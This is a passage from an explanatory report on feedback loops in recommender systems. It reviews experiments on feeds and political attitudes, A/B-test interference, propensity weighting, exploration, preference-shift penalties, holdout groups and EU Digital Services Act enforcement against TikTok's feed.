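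Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked feed, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets, so its results might differ.

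Experiments have produced mixed results on how recommendations affect the variety of what people consume. Barlacchi and colleagues cite studies in which recommendations reduced the diversity of listening over time, including the 2020 Spotify study by Holtz and colleagues. They also cite others in which recommendations helped individuals explore but concentrated overall demand on fewer items.

### Changes in opinion

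The same experiments also measured opinions or feelings towards political opponents.

| Comparison | Participants | Exposure | Difference in attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues: engagement-ranked instead of chronological tweets | 806 | About 20 tweets | Feelings towards opponents 0.17 SD worse |
| Liu and colleagues: slanted instead of balanced recommendations | 6,044 after exclusions | One session | Mostly none detected |
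| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | 727 | 7 days | Opponents rated 2.1 degrees warmer out of 100 |
| Piccardi and colleagues: more hostile posts | 529 | 7 days | Opponents rated 2.5 degrees cooler out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Policy and news opinions 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No significant change (0.02 SD) |

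Piccardi and colleagues found two effects of almost equal size, although the treatments differed greatly in size. One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, and the other saw 23% more. If attitudes changed in proportion to exposure, the first effect should have been about four times the second. The added posts may have been unusually influential, since the researchers chose ones that matched the participant's political views. Chance could also explain the similarity, because the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first effect and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the second. Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, gives both effects in the published version as about two points.

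Participants' anger and sadness changed by about four to five points on a 100-point scale while they were using the feed. A survey the day after the experiment showed no significant effect on the emotions they associated with their week on social media. The change in feelings towards opponents was still present in that survey, but one day is too short to show that it lasts.

Each of Liu and colleagues' experiments could reliably detect a fairly small effect, between 0.02 and 0.04 on an opinion scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question. The researchers found two significant effects of slanted recommendations, both in one experiment on the minimum wage. Conservatives moved 0.03 in the conservative direction, and moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

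The randomly assigned first video also slightly changed moderates' opinions when the later recommendations were slanted, which suggests that the method could detect persuasion. In a fourth experiment, 1,032 people watched fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect. These results are good evidence that a single YouTube session does not radicalize large numbers of people, at least on these two issues.

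On X, switching on the algorithmic feed changed users' opinions about current events more than their political identity. Among users who were switched to it, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither party identification nor hostility towards the other party changed significantly. The University of St.Gallen, one of the universities behind the study, suggests that political identities may take longer than several weeks to shift.

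An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no comparable change in opinions. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one during the 2020 US election campaign. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

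Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) studied people's tastes for items more directly than studies of political opinion can. In the laboratory, they found that showing people a system's predicted ratings shifted the preferences they then reported. If a platform trains on ratings collected this way, its predictions partly create the data that appear to confirm them. But people may rate an item higher because they saw a high prediction, without enjoying the item any more.

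### Why switching off may not undo switching on

The X experiment's two results look contradictory. If the algorithm makes people's opinions more conservative, removing it should make them less so. The reported estimates differ from equal and opposite effects by about 0.14 standard deviations, nearly three times the standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm's influence persists through the accounts people follow. Someone who discovers a conservative activist in the algorithmic feed and follows them will keep seeing that activist's posts in the chronological feed. To test this, the researchers examined participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher for people whose algorithm had been switched on than for people who had never left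 the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on these feeds.

This mechanism could also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where participants had already used the algorithmic feed before the experiment began. A user's list of followed accounts is a form of memory that doesn't fade on its own, and the convergence theorems for populations with memory don't cover such lasting influence. People may keep following an account only because they never get round to removing it, so the list can persist without a lasting change in taste.

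Another possible explanation is that the people who began on the chronological feed, having chosen it over the default, reacted differently to the same posts. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. Researchers could separate the two explanations by switching the algorithm on for people who had never used it, then switching it off again for a random half.

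### How a short experiment can miss slow drift

Suppose one session of slanted recommendations moves a person's opinion by 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale. An experiment with 2,000 people that can reliably detect a change of 0.03 would almost certainly miss that shift. Detecting it reliably would take about 900 times as many people, or 1.8 million, because the smallest detectable effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

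Whether such a small effect matters depends on how long it lasts. If people keep a fraction $r$ of the accumulated change from one session to the next, the total after many sessions approaches

$$\frac{0.001}{1-r}.$$

If they keep 80%, the total never exceeds 0.005. If they keep 99%, it approaches 0.1. If they keep all of it, it reaches 0.1 after 100 sessions and continues to grow. A single session gives the same result in all three cases, so it can't be used to determine which is true. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exposure over months or years could have effects they didn't measure.

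For the same reason, a short positive result doesn't show how large the effect will become. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated their opponents 2.11 degrees warmer after a week. The effect must level off at some point, because gaining another 2.11 degrees every week would add up to 110 degrees in a year, which is more than the whole scale. The experiment doesn't show when the effect levels off.

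A longer experiment would still miss changes that affect both groups. According to Milli and colleagues, the Facebook and Instagram study could not capture how people change what they post when an algorithm rewards some types of content. A user moved to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who are trying to succeed in the algorithmic one.

### An effect without a loop

A feed can influence people even if it never learns from them. A newspaper editor who favours crime stories may make readers more worried about crime without checking which stories they read. In the reranking experiment on X, the researchers reordered posts with a fixed rule, and the language model that classified the posts didn't learn from participants' clicks. The experiment therefore shows that a feed's content can change attitudes, but not that learning from clicks would produce such a feed.

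The conservative tilt that Gauthier and colleagues found may not come from a feedback loop either. The algorithm increased the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as Republicans and independents. It could have learned what users in general click, or the tilt could come from other choices in the ranking system, or both.

To see how much a feedback loop could add, suppose a platform raises a topic's share of exposures by 10 percentage points, which raises its share of clicks by 5 points. If the model is never retrained, the effect ends there. But if each extra point of clicks leads the next model to add 0.8 points of exposure, the 5 points of clicks bring 4 more points of exposure, which bring 2 more points of clicks, and so on. The total increase in clicks is then $5/(1-0.4)$, or about 8.3 points. An experiment that changes exposure once and keeps the model fixed measures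 only the initial 5-point increase.

The accounts people follow create another feedback loop, one that doesn't require retraining the model. The algorithm affects whom people follow, and those accounts then affect what people see, even in a feed with no algorithm. The X study provides evidence for both steps, though from a small group of users.

### When test groups share a model

To find out whether changes in users' behaviour alter the next model, researchers need to see how data from one group of users affects recommendations to others. In the country experiment by Brennan and colleagues, data from treated countries apparently influenced recommendations in control countries. This is direct field evidence of the effect, though it relies on a correlation. Brennan and colleagues call this spillover symbiosis bias because it also introduces error into comparisons between two algorithms.

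They argue that a test should include the loop between an algorithm and its own data, because that loop would continue if the platform adopted the algorithm. It should exclude the loop between the two competing algorithms, which would end with the test. In simplified notation, their model gives the outcome for user $i$ as

$$Y_i = b(a_i) + M\,d(a_i) + \sum_j w_{ij}\,g(a_i, a_j),$$

where $a_i$ is the algorithm that user $i$ gets and $b$ is its basic performance. The second term is the benefit of choosing from $M$ items. In the third, $w_{ij}$ measures how much user $j$'s data informs recommendations to user $i$, and $g$ is the value of those data, which can depend on both users' algorithms.

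Suppose a new algorithm explores more than the old one, and the number of items is the same for everyone. Before counting any benefit from the data, exploration reduces viewing from 10 minutes to 9. But it also produces more informative data, which add 3 minutes to everyone's viewing if all the data come from users of the new algorithm, compared with 1 minute if all come from users of the old one.

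| Design | New algorithm | Old algorithm | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm deployed to everyone (the true comparison) | 12 | 11 | +1 |
| Users split at random, shared data | 11 | 12 | −1 |
| Users split at random, separate data | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Groups of similar users assigned together | 11.8 | 11.2 | +0.6 |

With shared data, both algorithms get half their data from each group, so both gain 2 minutes and the new one looks worse. With separate logs, having half as much data hurts the new algorithm more. The last row assumes that 80% of the useful data about a user comes from their own group and the other 20% is split evenly between the two algorithms. Assigning similar users together then gives the estimate closest to the true effect, but only if the platform can identify which users' data inform one another's recommendations.

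Another approach keeps a shared log but gives less weight to examples that an algorithm would have been unlikely to collect itself. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* does this with an additional model that estimates how likely each example is to have come from each group. Brennan and colleagues note that these probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

Test groups can also affect each other through the items. If a new algorithm gives an unknown video its first thousand views, users of the old algorithm may see it too. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) describes a design that prevents this by splitting both users and items, for example by showing 5% of users only a particular 5% of the items. In an ordinary test, 5% of users would spread their views across all the items, so each new item would get only a twentieth of the extra exposure it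 would get if every user had the new algorithm.

*Online Matching* (2023) describes a test of this design on roughly ten million recent videos, divided into ten slices. Each experiment used one slice and 6% of user traffic. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) applies the design over longer periods, counting how many items pass a set number of positive interactions within seven days or three months after the platform has explored them. This measure covers more of the loop than immediate clicks because it follows items from their first exposures to their later success, but it doesn't track changes in users' tastes.

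### Which links the evidence supports

The claim that ranking changes what people see is well supported, because researchers have compared different feeds for the same people and found large differences in what the feeds showed. There is also good evidence that exposure changes behaviour, including what people watch and how much they engage. Part of this effect occurs because a different feed gives people different items to click.

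Experiments disagree about whether recommendations change attitudes. Changing the amount of hostile content on X for a week changed feelings towards opponents, and switching X's algorithm on for seven weeks changed some political opinions. Switching the algorithm off on X, Facebook or Instagram had no detectable effect on attitudes, and slanted recommendations on a YouTube-like site had little or none. These results can all be correct, because the experiments changed different things, for different people and for different lengths of time. The experiments provide little evidence about lasting changes in taste, because none of the field experiments later offered both groups the same items to see whether their choices still differed.

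When users' behaviour changes, so does the data used to train the next model, but few of these experiments measured how strongly this affects what users see. LinkedIn's early tests of daily updating varied how recently the model had been trained, but they measured engagement rather than changes in users. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the difficulty of studying feedback loops partly to limited access to companies' data and short observation periods. To measure the whole loop, a platform would have to follow the same users through several rounds of retraining, while a comparison group used a model that didn't learn from their clicks.

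## How the loop can be corrected, measured or limited

A platform can correct part of the loop without measuring all of it. Exposure is the easiest part to correct, because the platform decides who sees each item and can record the probability of each choice. Tastes are much harder to correct for because logs don't record them.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of exposure

Suppose a recommender serves 1,000 users, 500 of whom are gardening fans. If everyone saw a particular gardening video, the fans would click it 30% of the time and the others 2%, for an average of 16%. But the recommender shows it to 90% of the fans and only 10% of the others.

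| | Fans | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Propensity | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Exposures | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Clicks | 135 | 1 | 136 |
| Clicks divided by propensity | 150 | 10 | 160 |

The click-through rate in the log is 136 out of 500, or 27.2%, which is far too high as a forecast for all users. Dividing each click by its propensity, the probability that the user was shown the video, corrects this. For every non-fan who saw the video, nine did not, so each click from this group counts as ten. The weighted total is 160 clicks from 1,000 users, or 16%.

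Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, use this method to test and train recommenders. They compare showing someone an item to giving a patient a drug. Doctors who give a drug mainly to patients they expect to benefit will overestimate how well it would work for everyone. With $U$ users and $I$ items, the weighted estimate of a model's loss is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{UI}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{in the log}} \frac{\ell_{ui}}{p_{ui}},$$

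where $\ell_{ui}$ is the loss on user $u$ and item $i$, and $p_{ui}$ is the propensity. On average over the random choice of who sees what, this equals the loss over every possible pair, including pairs missing from the log. To train a model this way, engineers minimize the same weighted sum.

Now suppose that earlier recommendations had already changed the fans, who used to click such videos only 20% of the time. The average across all users was then 11%. The weighted estimate is still 16%, which is correct for today's users but doesn't show that the average rose from 11%. In the notation of distribution shift, the weights correct for which users saw the video, $P(x)$, but take each user's current chance of clicking, $P(y \mid x)$, as given.

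Without weights, a test can rank two models in the wrong order. Schnabel and colleagues used a model to fill in a complete table of MovieLens ratings, then revealed about 5% of it, mostly high ratings. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to many one-star films, and another did so for the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 for the first set and 0.026 for the second, but the unweighted estimates were 0.011 and 0.173 because the revealed data contained so few one-star ratings. The weighted estimates matched the true errors on average.

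They also tested the method on real ratings. Models learned from Yahoo users' ratings of songs they had chosen to rate, then predicted ratings of randomly chosen songs. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. In a smaller experiment with 290 people shopping for coats, the error fell from 1.202 to 1.093. The large gain on songs should be treated with some caution, because the propensities there came partly from a small sample of random ratings that the unweighted model didn't get. The coat experiment used no such sample, and the gain was only 9%.

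### Rare and impossible exposures

Small propensities make the estimate unstable. If the recommender showed the gardening video to only 1% of the non-fans, about five of them would see it, and each click would count as 100. About 90% of the time, none of them would click, and the estimate would be 15%. With one click, it would be 25%. The estimate is right on average, but when a single estimate is close to 16%, that is usually luck. Most items on a real platform have propensities far smaller than 1%.

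Schnabel and colleagues also tried dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of pairs. If the platform happened to show the video to 60 non-fans instead of 50, the plain method would count them as 600 people but still divide by 1,000, while the alternative would divide by 1,100. This often makes the estimate steadier but adds a small bias. Their theory also suggests that engineers may do better by deliberately overestimating the smallest propensities, since this limits the largest weights.

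A propensity of zero is worse, because there are no clicks to multiply. If the recommender never showed the video to non-fans, the estimate would be 15% whether non-fans would click 2% or 20% of the time, even though the true average in the second case would be 25%. A recommender that always shows the highest-scoring items gives all other items a propensity of zero, as the greedy ranker did with item A after its unlucky start.

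Platforms often don't know the propensities, either because they never recorded them or because users chose the items themselves. They can use estimates instead, but errors in the estimates carry over into the result. If engineers believed that 60% of fans had seen the video when 90% had, they would arrive at 23.5% instead of 16%. Schnabel and colleagues found that rough estimates still helped, and in their simulations the weighted tests never did worse than the unweighted one. But Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems*, point out that the method needs a deployed model that chooses partly at random, covers every item and logs accurate propensities, and that these conditions are hard to meet in practice.

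A platform can use the same arithmetic to account for people who have left. In the earlier example, the average success rate rose from 60% to 67% when half of the badly served group left. Counting each remaining member of that group twice brings it back to 60%. This works only if the people who stayed resemble those who left, and if some of each kind stayed. Even then, the reweighting corrects only the estimate. De Pasquale and colleagues warn that a correction made at a single point in time may fail in a closed loop, because the feedback continues and can bring the disparity back.

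### A correction for many rounds

Schnabel and colleagues deal with a single log. When a platform retrains its model repeatedly, the exposures in round five depend on the clicks in rounds one to four. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) adapt the weights to repeated retraining in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*.

Let $A_s$ be the recommendations in round $s$ and $R_s$ the ratings that follow. Krauth and colleagues want to learn from $P(R_s \mid do(A_s = a))$, the distribution of ratings that would follow if someone set the recommendations to $a$ regardless of past ratings. In their causal diagram, past ratings affect the next recommendations only through the model fitted in the previous round. The platform still has that model, so it can calculate how likely each recommendation was and use that probability to weight the rating.

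Plain weighting breaks down if a platform never recommends the same item to a user twice, because the item's propensity falls to zero after the first time. Their algorithm, CAFL (causal adjustment for feedback loops), fills the gap with responses from rounds in which the recommendation was still possible. In the simplest version, the platform makes one recommendation per round. After $t$ rounds, a rating from round $s$ has the weight

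$$W = \frac{N}{N-s}\left[(t-s) + \frac{N-t}{N-s+1}\cdot\frac{1}{p}\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of user-item pairs and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to this pair in round $s$. With 1,000 pairs and 100 rounds, a rating from round 50 has a weight of 1,000 if the model chose at random. The weight is 526 if the model was twice as likely as chance to pick that pair, and 1,947 if it was half as likely.

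The proof assumes that recommending an item to one person doesn't affect how anyone rates other items in the same round, or how other people rate that item. It also assumes that every user-item pair has some chance of being selected in at least one round. A user's response to an item must stay the same over time, which rules out boredom and acquired tastes. Krauth and colleagues suggest handling changing tastes by giving the model the date as an input. Its predictions could then adjust to a change, but the model wouldn't identify the cause, so the gardening log with two possible histories would still be ambiguous.

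They tested CAFL only in simulations. In one comparison with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, it reduced the mean squared error from 2.001 to 1.818, while the best earlier correction reached 1.896. In two other environments it predicted ratings better than an uncorrected model, but a model trained on randomly chosen user-item pairs usually did better than both. Weighting can reduce the bias from a skewed log, but it can't add the information that a more varied log would contain.

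CAFL had mixed effects on homogenization. It made users' recommendations overlap less in an environment based on MovieLens, but more in a version of the environment that Chaney and colleagues designed. Training on random data also increased overlap in the second environment. Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback can sometimes reduce homogenization. This complicates the earlier finding by Chaney's team that feedback increases it, although the two studies used different comparisons. Chaney's team measured overlap against an ideal ranking, while Krauth's team isolated the effect of feedback by comparing the ordinary model with one trained on random data.

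CAFL removes the bias that past recommendations cause in the model's estimates. The paper claims that this "provably" breaks feedback loops, but the recommender still determines what people see next, and what they see can still change them.

### What exploration buys and costs

Exploration shows users items that the ranker would otherwise not show, which provides data that reweighting cannot. On the platform with two items, exploration lowered the click rate by one percentage point but kept the ranker from getting stuck with the worse item. In the large video test described in *Online Matching*, exploration reduced overall engagement by 0.05%, which would be about two seconds for someone who watches an hour of video a day.

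Jadidinejad and colleagues checked whether exploration makes logs more reliable. They used a Yahoo news dataset in which the site had picked articles at random, and imitated a deployed recommender by keeping only the cases where the random article matched the recommender's choice. They then scored two ranking methods, BPR and WARP, from 0 to 1. WARP scored higher on the random data (0.240 to 0.222), but BPR scored higher on data it had collected without exploring (0.852 to 0.839). The two methods tied on data that BPR had collected by drawing articles at random in proportion to their transformed scores.

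The tie is consistent with the idea that exploration makes a log less biased towards the model that collected it. But the margins of error were between about 0.03 and 0.10, so chance could explain these differences. Most scores also fell with exploration. The researchers describe this as worse performance, but the test data had become more varied and therefore harder to predict, so the lower scores don't show that readers got worse recommendations.

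The best evidence on long-term benefits comes from the Google experiments in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*. The researchers reserved some slots in a short-video feed for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had enough positive interactions, it lost access to these slots and competed in the ordinary ranking. The number of videos that gained over 100 further positive interactions within a week rose by 119%. Over three months, the numbers passing 10,000, one million and ten million each rose by about half, so exploration found future hits as well as videos with small audiences.

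To test whether users benefit from a larger choice, the researchers hid a random share of all videos from a group of users for four weeks. The number of "satisfied daily active users" fell further the more videos they hid, and the loss grew over the four weeks. They infer that exploration, which enlarges the choice, makes people more satisfied in the long run. This is plausible, but hiding videos at random also removes established favourites, so the gain from adding newly discovered videos may be smaller than the loss from removing old ones.

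Exploration may not always make recommendations worse, even in the short term. In a six-week test, the same researchers replaced each video's score with a random draw around the model's prediction. The draws varied more when the model was less certain, so unfamiliar videos sometimes got a high score. Positive interactions with recent videos rose by 1.2–2.6%, users responded well to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied users increased.

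More varied recommendations can be less relevant. In offline tests, *Exploration on Demand* (2025) found that its exploration method produced the most varied and unexpected lists, but standard methods produced much more relevant ones. Such tests use logs from existing recommenders, so they probably understate the relevance of unfamiliar items.

Exploration alone also doesn't keep users' interests from drifting. In Jiang's simulation, a little randomness made interests drift faster, and even random recommendations didn't stop the drift unless the pool of items kept growing.

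### Forecasting and penalizing a change in taste

To limit preference shift, a platform would need to know before deploying a new recommender how it will change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues propose a way to estimate this from past logs.

Engineers first train a model on what the platform showed each user and what the user chose. The model estimates the user's preferences at each step, then uses a fixed formula, called the choice model, to predict the next choice. In the experiments, the chance of choosing item $x$ was proportional to its share of the list multiplied by $e^{\beta x^\top u}$, where $u$ is the user's preference vector and $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose what they prefer.

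Engineers then simulate the new recommender. It offers a list, and the user model simulates a choice. The simulation adds both to the history, which the user model uses to estimate the next preferences. Repeating this many times gives a forecast of how preferences would change.

The forecast needs something to compare with. Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts" as changes that the designers trust not to be particularly harmful. They use two: no change from the user's initial preferences, and the change that would occur if recommendations were random, which they call the natural shift. They measure the distance from a safe shift as

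$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user picks under the new recommender, $u_t$ is the user's preferences at that point, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what those preferences would have been under the safe shift. The distance is large when the recommender satisfies a taste that the user wouldn't otherwise have had. To penalize such changes, engineers train the recommender to choose items that would also appeal to the user with the safe preferences.

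The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. They made users choose more consistently near two of the directions, which gave the recommender an incentive to shift preferences toward them because it could get more engagement there. The table gives total engagement over a session, judged by the users' actual preferences and by both kinds of safe preference.

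| Engagement judged by | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural shift | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Measured by the sum, the recommender trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was 35% worse than the myopic one, which was 40% worse than the penalized one. Ordinary reinforcement learning got the most engagement under users' changed preferences, but the items they chose had slightly negative value under their initial preferences. The myopic recommender also moved users towards the same region, but less strongly.

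The comparison favours the penalized recommender because it was trained to maximize the same sum that the researchers used to grade it. With the penalty, engagement was also 30% lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning and 8% lower than with the myopic recommender. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that earns money from engagement would notice either drop.

These figures also rest on the assumption that engineers know exactly how users change. When the researchers trained and graded the recommenders with a user model learned from 7,500 simulated sessions, the penalized version still came out ahead. But the learned model missed much of the harm from the unpenalized recommender, giving it a score of 7.17 when its true score was 3.36.

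### What the forecast takes for granted

Inferring preferences from behaviour depends entirely on the choice model. Carroll and colleagues tried a deliberately inaccurate one and found that the estimates remained close to the best possible. On a real platform, though, engineers could check only the predicted choices, because nobody has a record of people's true preferences. If users tap whatever comes first and the choice model ignores position, this habit will show up in the estimates as a preference.

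The user model must also predict how people will react to a recommender they have never used. In the simulation, a model trained on data from a mixture of other recommenders predicted the effects of random recommendations well. The researchers hope that real logs will be similarly diverse, but a new recommender may lead people into sequences of items that appear in no log. When several explanations fit a log, as they did with the gardening log, a model may also fit it perfectly and still give the wrong forecast.

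The natural shift is also open to dispute. Random recommendations depend on the platform's catalog, so if 70% of its videos are pranks, the "natural" taste is one formed by watching mostly pranks. Few people would choose videos at random if they had no recommender. Carroll and colleagues present random recommendations as an approximation. They would prefer to compare with people who could see and consider everything on offer, but no such people exist.

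A penalty on any departure from these baselines also discourages changes that people want. Suppose someone would value a jazz recording at 0.2 without the recommender but comes to value it at 0.8 after using it. The distance is 0.6, the same as it would be for a gambling video with those values. The researchers accept that their method will penalize some harmless recommenders, and they don't want a system that tries to keep everyone's preferences fixed. To distinguish jazz from gambling, a platform would need to know which changes its users would welcome.

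### Asking people instead of counting clicks

Platforms can use surveys to ask people about that directly, and about whether a video was worth watching, but few people respond. If a platform asks about one exposure in 1,000 and 2% of people reply, a million exposures produce 20 answers. At a click-through rate of 5%, the same exposures produce 50,000 clicks. Google's count of satisfied users therefore relies on a model that predicts how people would answer. De Pasquale and colleagues say that sparse data and delayed feedback make it hard to optimize for satisfaction or for how long people stay.

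People who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. A platform can weight the answers by each person's chance of replying, just as it weights clicks by the chance of exposure. People who have stopped using the app have no chance of seeing a survey in it, so the platform would have to contact them some other way.

A better target changes what the loop rewards, but the loop continues. The satisfaction model learns from answers about items the previous model selected, and those answers can change along with people's tastes. Someone whose feed has gradually made her keen on celebrity gossip may truthfully say she is satisfied with it. If we replace "clicks" with "says she is satisfied" in the coin example, every number stays the same.

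The choice of survey questions also matters. For instance, the feeds that Milli and colleagues built from people's stated wishes contained fewer tweets from political opponents. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the platform is meant to give people what they ask for or to expose them to other views.

### Keeping a comparison group

A long-running holdout group is a random sample of users whom the platform keeps on a different system for months or years. It can reveal slow changes that short tests miss. In Google's experiment with hidden videos, a test that stopped after the first week would have understated the harm. What a holdout measures depends on the feed the group gets.

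| Holdout group's feed | What the difference from other users includes |
|---|---|
| Newest posts first | All effects of the recommender, whether or not it learns from clicks |
| The recommender, with no further retraining | The feedback loop, and the benefit of keeping up with new items and events |
| A model retrained only on randomly chosen exposures | The effect of learning from its own recommendations, and any difference in the amount of data |

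The number of people needed is manageable. In the coin example, users who lean towards gardening click 75% of the time under the stable model and 70% without influence. With one exposure per person, about 1,250 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Detecting a difference of one percentage point would require about 33,000 people in each group.

Keeping the groups comparable is harder. If the holdout feed is duller and drives away casual users, the click rate among those who remain will rise, even though nobody's taste has changed. The platform therefore has to follow everyone it assigned to either group, including those who stop using the app.

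The recommender also affects holdout users indirectly. They see videos it made popular among other users, and they may still follow accounts it led them to before the holdout began. Enrolling people when they first join the platform would avoid the influence of earlier recommendations. Splitting the videos as well as the users between the two groups would reduce the effect on popularity, but keeping two separate sets of videos for years would be impractical.

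To find out whether tastes differ, the platform would also have to offer both groups the same items at the end of the study, as in the gardening experiment.

### Scrutiny under the Digital Services Act

Only the platform can normally set up such a group, but the European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some influence over what platforms examine. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks from recommender systems. They must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Approved researchers can request internal data to study the risks, and platforms must give qualifying researchers access to public data.

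In November 2026, the European Commission applied the Digital Services Act to the feedback loop in TikTok's recommender, preliminarily finding the "For You" feed in breach over its "rabbit hole effect" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The Commission objects that the system treats repeated viewing of videos about weight loss or body image as a sign of interest and recommends more of them (Bot Mutiny, *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026). It also considers TikTok's risk assessment inadequate and its safeguards ineffective, and wants the company to redesign the feed (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). TikTok rejects the findings as inaccurate and could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

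This complaint is mainly about exposure. The Commission argues that repeatedly seeing such videos can itself make people anxious or worsen an eating disorder, so it doesn't have to prove that TikTok changed anyone's tastes. That makes the case easier to support with existing evidence than a claim about preference shift.

The findings are preliminary, and enforcement has been slow. According to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), this is the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, and the company has so far faced no far-reaching consequences. In February 2026, the Commission had already objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications and called for changes to its recommender. A researcher interviewed at the time for Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) noted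 that the process had taken a year or more in earlier cases.

A feed without profiling helps people who want to leave a narrow feed, but it removes only part of the loop. If it ranks posts by overall popularity, posts that did well early still get more exposure. If it shows followed accounts, it can preserve the old recommender's influence, as the experiment on X suggests. It can't replace a holdout group, because people who choose it probably differ from those who don't.

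The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, according to the Hungarian news site Economx (*Veszélyben a TikTok Európában?*). Public posts would help researchers study what a platform contains, but to correct for exposure they would also need to know what the platform showed to whom, and with what probability. They would need some random variation in what people saw to separate a recommender's influence from changes that would have happened anyway.

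### Which change each remedy addresses

Some remedies act on the whole loop. Regularization weakens it, and context swapping aims to remove a learner's reward for changing its own users. The other remedies address particular changes in the data.

| Remedy | What users see | Which users stay | What users want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity weighting | Corrects estimates for items with some chance of exposure | Corrects averages if those who stayed resemble those who left | No correction |
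| CAFL | Corrects estimates over many rounds | No correction | Assumes responses don't change |
| Exploration | Provides data on neglected items, at some cost in engagement | May keep people whom the old model served badly | Can slow the drift or speed it up |
| Penalty on forecast preference shifts | Changes the selection, but doesn't correct the log | No correction | Limits the shift if the user model and baseline are sound |
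| Survey targets | Change what the ranking rewards | Miss people who have left unless the platform contacts them | Can count a changed taste as satisfaction |
| Long-running holdout | Measures the effect | Measures the effect if the platform follows everyone it assigned | Measures the effect if both groups later see the same items |
| Feed without profiling | Removes personal profiling, but not popularity effects | Gives dissatisfied users an alternative to leaving | Reduces further influence, but may not undo past influence |
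| Risk assessment and data access | Can expose harmful patterns | Can reveal who leaves if the data include them | Need random variation to identify the cause |
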